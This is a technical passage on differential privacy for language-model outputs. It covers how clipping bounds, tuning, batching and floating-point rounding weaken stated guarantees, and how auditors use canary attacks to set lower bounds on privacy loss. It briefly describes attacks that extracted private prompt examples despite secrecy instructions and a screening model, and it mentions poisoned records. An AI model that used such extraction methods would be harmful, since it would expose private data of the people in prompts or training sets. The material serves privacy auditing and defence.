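The formulas for clipping treat C as a fixed number. If the owner sets C to the size of the largest response, one record can change both C and the amount of noise. Suppose 1,000 responses have an average of 0 and the largest is 1, so C is 1. For a stated ε of 1, the Laplace noise on the average has scale 0.002. If one response changes from 0 to 1,000, C becomes 1,000, the average becomes 1 and the noise scale becomes 2. A published average of 1 is then quite likely with the changed response and practically impossible without it. The privacy loss at that published average is about 493, and a larger response would increase it.

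The owner can avoid this by choosing C from public data or by using part of the privacy budget to estimate it privately. *InvisibleInk*'s formula for C does not use the contents of the documents, so C reveals nothing about those contents.

Trying several settings and keeping the best one also uses the private data. Suppose each run has ε = 1 and gives a good or a poor result. A poor result has probability 73% on one dataset and 27% on its neighbour, a ratio of e. If the owner makes ten runs and publishes the best result, that result is poor only when all ten are poor. This happens 4.4% of the time on the first dataset and about twice in a million on the other, a ratio of e^10. The published result therefore has an ε of 10, even though the owner never publishes the other nine.

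Amin and colleagues' method makes this kind of search hard to avoid, because its privacy loss depends on how many tokens come from private logits, which the owner does not know in advance. *InvisibleInk* set the noise to match the share in its experiments, which was about 25%. An owner who measures that share on private records has already used those records once.

Ponomareva and colleagues warn that many academic papers leave out the privacy loss from tuning. They also warn about the tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens. If its vocabulary comes from private text, a rare surname could appear in it as a token, and no amount of noise added during training would hide that.

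### Batches and people with several records

The proof for Amin and colleagues' method assumes that each record's batch depends only on that record's text, and that the summed logits are divided by a number chosen in advance. According to *InvisibleInk*, their code instead drew fixed-size batches at random and divided by the batch size. The stated guarantee, for adding or removing a record, therefore does not cover the experiments. A guarantee for replacing a record with a blank does cover them, because the number of records then stays the same and one record affects only one batch.

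Other ways of forming batches can weaken the guarantee much more. If an owner sorts the records alphabetically and cuts the list into 50 batches, a new record at the top pushes one record from each batch into the next, so nearly every batch loses one record and gains another. If the owner calculated ε = 1 at δ = 10⁻⁶ for one record added to one batch, the same formulas now give ε of about 17, because fifty batches change instead of one and each averaged logit can move twice as far.

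When one person has several records, the privacy loss depends on how those records are split among batches. If five records fall into five different batches, the person's total ρ is five times the value for one record. If all five fall into the same batch, they can move its averaged logits five times as far, and ρ is 25 times as large. A stated ε of 1 per record becomes about 2.3 for the person if the records are in separate batches and 5.3 if they share one. Grouping similar records makes medians more stable, but it also makes one patient's notes more likely to share a batch. To protect people, the data owner has to limit how many records each person contributes or treat all of a person's records as one.

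### Rounding in the computer's arithmetic

Privacy proofs use exact numbers, but computers normally store numbers with limited precision. *Implementing the Exponential Mechanism with Base-2 Differential Privacy* (Ilvento, 2019) shows that this difference can destroy the exponential mechanism's guarantee. A computer rounds a small enough number to zero. It also loses a small number when adding it to a much larger one if the result has too few digits to show the difference. Either kind of rounding can turn an option's tiny positive probability into exactly zero. If the option remains possible on a neighbouring dataset, its privacy loss is infinite, whatever ε the formula gives. In the worst cases that Ilvento constructed, a single answer almost always revealed which of two datasets had been used.

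Additive noise has a related problem because software can produce only some of the possible values of Laplace noise. Ilvento describes an earlier finding by Mironov that the last digits of a noisy number can reveal the original number.

Clipping makes extreme probabilities less common but does not eliminate rounding problems. With logits between −10 and 10 and a temperature of 1, the least likely token can be about two billionths as likely as the most likely one. A common 32-bit format can store a number that small, but its values near 1 are about 10⁻⁷ apart, so adding two billionths to a running total near 1 leaves the total unchanged. A sampler that relies on such totals might never choose some tokens.

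Ilvento's repair replaces powers of e with powers of 2. If each step down in score halves an option's weight, the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, which a computer can store exactly. High-precision software can then add the weights and draw an option without rounding. With a sensitivity of one step, this example has an ε of 2 ln 2, or about 1.39. Approximation occurs only when the parameter is converted to an ordinary ε for reporting. The method also allows finer settings, and Ilvento published working code.

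To use exact arithmetic with a language model, the owner could round the clipped logits to a fixed grid before summing them. This does not raise the sensitivity if the clip bounds lie on the grid. Running time can still depend on private data, and exact arithmetic only partly addresses that.

### Turning an attack into a lower bound

An auditor starts with two neighbouring datasets. One usually contains a canary, which is a record made up to be easy to detect. The auditor runs the mechanism many times on each dataset and has an attacker guess from each output whether the canary was present. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of runs with the canary in which the attacker says "present", and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of runs without it. The definition of differential privacy requires TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ, so

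ε ≥ ln( (TPR − δ) / FPR ).

Suppose the auditor makes 10,000 runs on each dataset, and the attacker says "present" in 4,000 runs with the canary and 500 runs without it. The true-positive rate is then 40% and the false-positive rate 5%, so the formula gives ln 8, or 2.08, when δ is negligible. Because chance could have affected both rates, the auditor also calculates limits for them. With 95% confidence, the true-positive rate is at least 39.0% and the false-positive rate at most about 5.5%, which lowers the result to 1.97. A claim of ε = 1 is therefore almost certainly false. A claim of ε = 8 could be true, but this attack provides little evidence for it.

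*How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to private synthetic data, explains why audits report a lower bound on ε. An attack shows only that the leakage is at least as large as the attack needed to succeed, and a better attack could reveal more leakage. If the bound stays low despite the auditor's best efforts, we can be more confident in the mechanism.

The number of runs limits the largest ε an audit can demonstrate. If the attacker makes no false positives in 10,000 runs without the canary, the observed false positive rate is zero and the formula gives an infinite ε. But the true rate could still be as high as 0.037%, so the audit can demonstrate an ε of only 7.9, even if the attacker detects every canary. Demonstrating an ε of 16 this way would take about 33 million runs without the canary.

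An auditor who knows that a mechanism uses Gaussian noise can derive a stronger lower bound on ε from the same rates. In the example, the rates imply that the two output distributions are at least 1.32 standard deviations apart, which raises the bound from 1.97 to about 6.1 at δ = 10⁻⁵. This increase is only as reliable as the assumption that the noise is Gaussian.

### Audits of voting services

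Each answer from a voting service reveals very little, so an audit needs a huge number of answers. In *Auditing Private Prediction*, Chadha, Jagielski and colleagues (2024) needed about 100 million trials per question. Because they could not train hundreds of models for each trial, they used a limited number of training runs to estimate how often the models gave each answer, then simulated the votes and the noise.

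They could not simply add up lower bounds on ε from different questions, because the sum is not a valid lower bound on the total. Rényi divergences do add up, so they audited those instead. If the attacker says "present" with probability p on one dataset and q on the other, the divergence of order α is at least

ln( p^α · q^(1−α) + (1 − p)^α · (1 − q)^(1−α) ) / (α − 1).

For rates of 40% and 5%, this is about 1.3 at order 2.

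Chadha and colleagues tested PATE and three similar methods. In CaPC, each of several organisations trains a model on its own records. In PromptPATE, each voter is a language model with one private example in its prompt. PATE, CaPC and PromptPATE had 200 or 250 voters. Private-kNN uses the records' labels as votes. For each question, it takes a random 20% of the records and counts the labels of the 200 most similar to the question.

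For PATE, CaPC and PromptPATE, the accounting that lowers its estimate of privacy loss when voters agree still gave a higher figure than an exact calculation for the same votes. The strongest attacks on PromptPATE came close to the exact figure, while those on CaPC fell somewhat further short and those on PATE fell furthest short. PATE divides its records at random before training, which makes it harder to predict whether one record will change a vote. For Private-kNN, even the strongest attack fell far below the proven limit, which does not take the actual votes into account.

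Poisoning, or adding a record with a deliberately wrong label, increased the leakage from PATE. It made little difference for CaPC and PromptPATE, where an ordinary record could already change a vote reliably. In Private-kNN's text tasks, leakage roughly doubled when an attacker could choose a record's numerical features directly instead of choosing a real text.

Control over the questions mattered more. The strongest attackers repeatedly asked the same revealing question. When the attacker could add a poisoned record but had to use ordinary test questions, leakage was negligible for PATE but still substantial for PromptPATE, because one malicious example can change a voter's answer to every question. A service can limit repeated-question attacks by storing each answer and returning it whenever the same question is asked again. The results are also encouraging for PATE's student model, which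 learns only from answers to ordinary questions.

These comparisons are more reliable than the ε values in the paper's charts. Chadha and colleagues converted measured divergences into those values with a formula that is valid for upper bounds on privacy loss, so the values are not strict lower bounds. The researchers acknowledge this and also report the unconverted divergences.

### Audits of prompts and clipped scores

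In *ContextLeak*, Choi, Cao and colleagues (2025) audited methods that use private examples in a prompt to answer questions. They replaced one example with a canary, such as a string of random characters, and asked a question designed to reveal whether the canary was there. Neither instructions to keep the examples secret nor a second language model that screened the answers stopped the attack.

For a differentially private method with a single prompt, the measured leakage was close to the stated ε. With many prompts, it was much lower, even when the method added no noise. Voting still needs noise to be safe, because a guarantee has to cover ties, where one extra vote decides the result, as well as cases where all the other votes agree and an extra one changes nothing.

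Xia and colleagues came closest to auditing a generator that clips logits when they tested the product of experts from *Private PoEtry*, which clips log-probabilities. At temperature zero, a language model gives almost the same scores every time, so they saved the scores and simulated the private step hundreds of thousands of times without rerunning the model for each value of ε. The table gives the ε they demonstrated at δ = 10⁻⁵ for an attacker who saw only the final answer. They had already corrected the sensitivity of the noisy average and the noise formula for voting.

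| Stated ε | Noisy voting | Product of experts | Noisy average of answer vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1.92 | 1.75 | 1.40 |
| 4 | 3.93 | 3.63 | 2.81 |
| 8 | 7.88 | 6.72 | 5.61 |
| 16 | 15.06 | 7.65 | 10.97 |

No result exceeds the stated value. For the product of experts, the audit demonstrated most of the stated privacy loss up to ε = 4, so an owner should not assume that the formula greatly overstates the loss. The result at ε = 16 is much lower mainly because the number of trials was limited. Auditing the noisy average fully would require two answers whose vectors point in opposite directions, at a distance of 2, but the best pairs Xia and colleagues could find were about 1.5 apart.

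The product of experts gives one-word answers, whereas a page of generated text contains hundreds of tokens that depend on one another. If a generator samples from clipped logits, its owner can instead calculate each token's privacy loss directly, as with a rewriter, by comparing the token's probability with and without one document. If the absolute value of the loss ever exceeds 2Δ/T, the sensitivity or the code is wrong.

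Audits of whole synthetic texts are less precise. *Canaries in the Bank* (2026) describes an audit of private evolution (the family of methods that includes AugPE) that measured the protection of users rather than single records. Practical attacks fell well short of the theoretical limit. Datasets of highly random, made-up text brought the measured ε closer to the stated one, but a precise audit needed many repeated runs and would be expensive for a working service. *Phantoms and Disclosures* (2026) proposes an audit that needs the synthetic text but not the model or canaries inserted by the owner.

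### What a stated guarantee should specify

To judge a guarantee for a method that bounds a model's outputs, a reader needs to know:

- the values of ε and δ, and whether the owner fixed them in advance or calculated them from the private data;
- which data they cover, such as training records, examples in a prompt or a user's own document;
- whether they protect a record or a person, and how many records one person can have;
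- how neighbouring datasets differ;
- how many answers or tokens the total covers, and which accounting method produced it;
- what the attacker can see besides the answers, such as logits, model weights or the calculated privacy loss;
- how the owner chose the clip bound and other settings, and whether the total includes the cost of tuning;
- how the software handles rounding, and what any audit of the actual code found.
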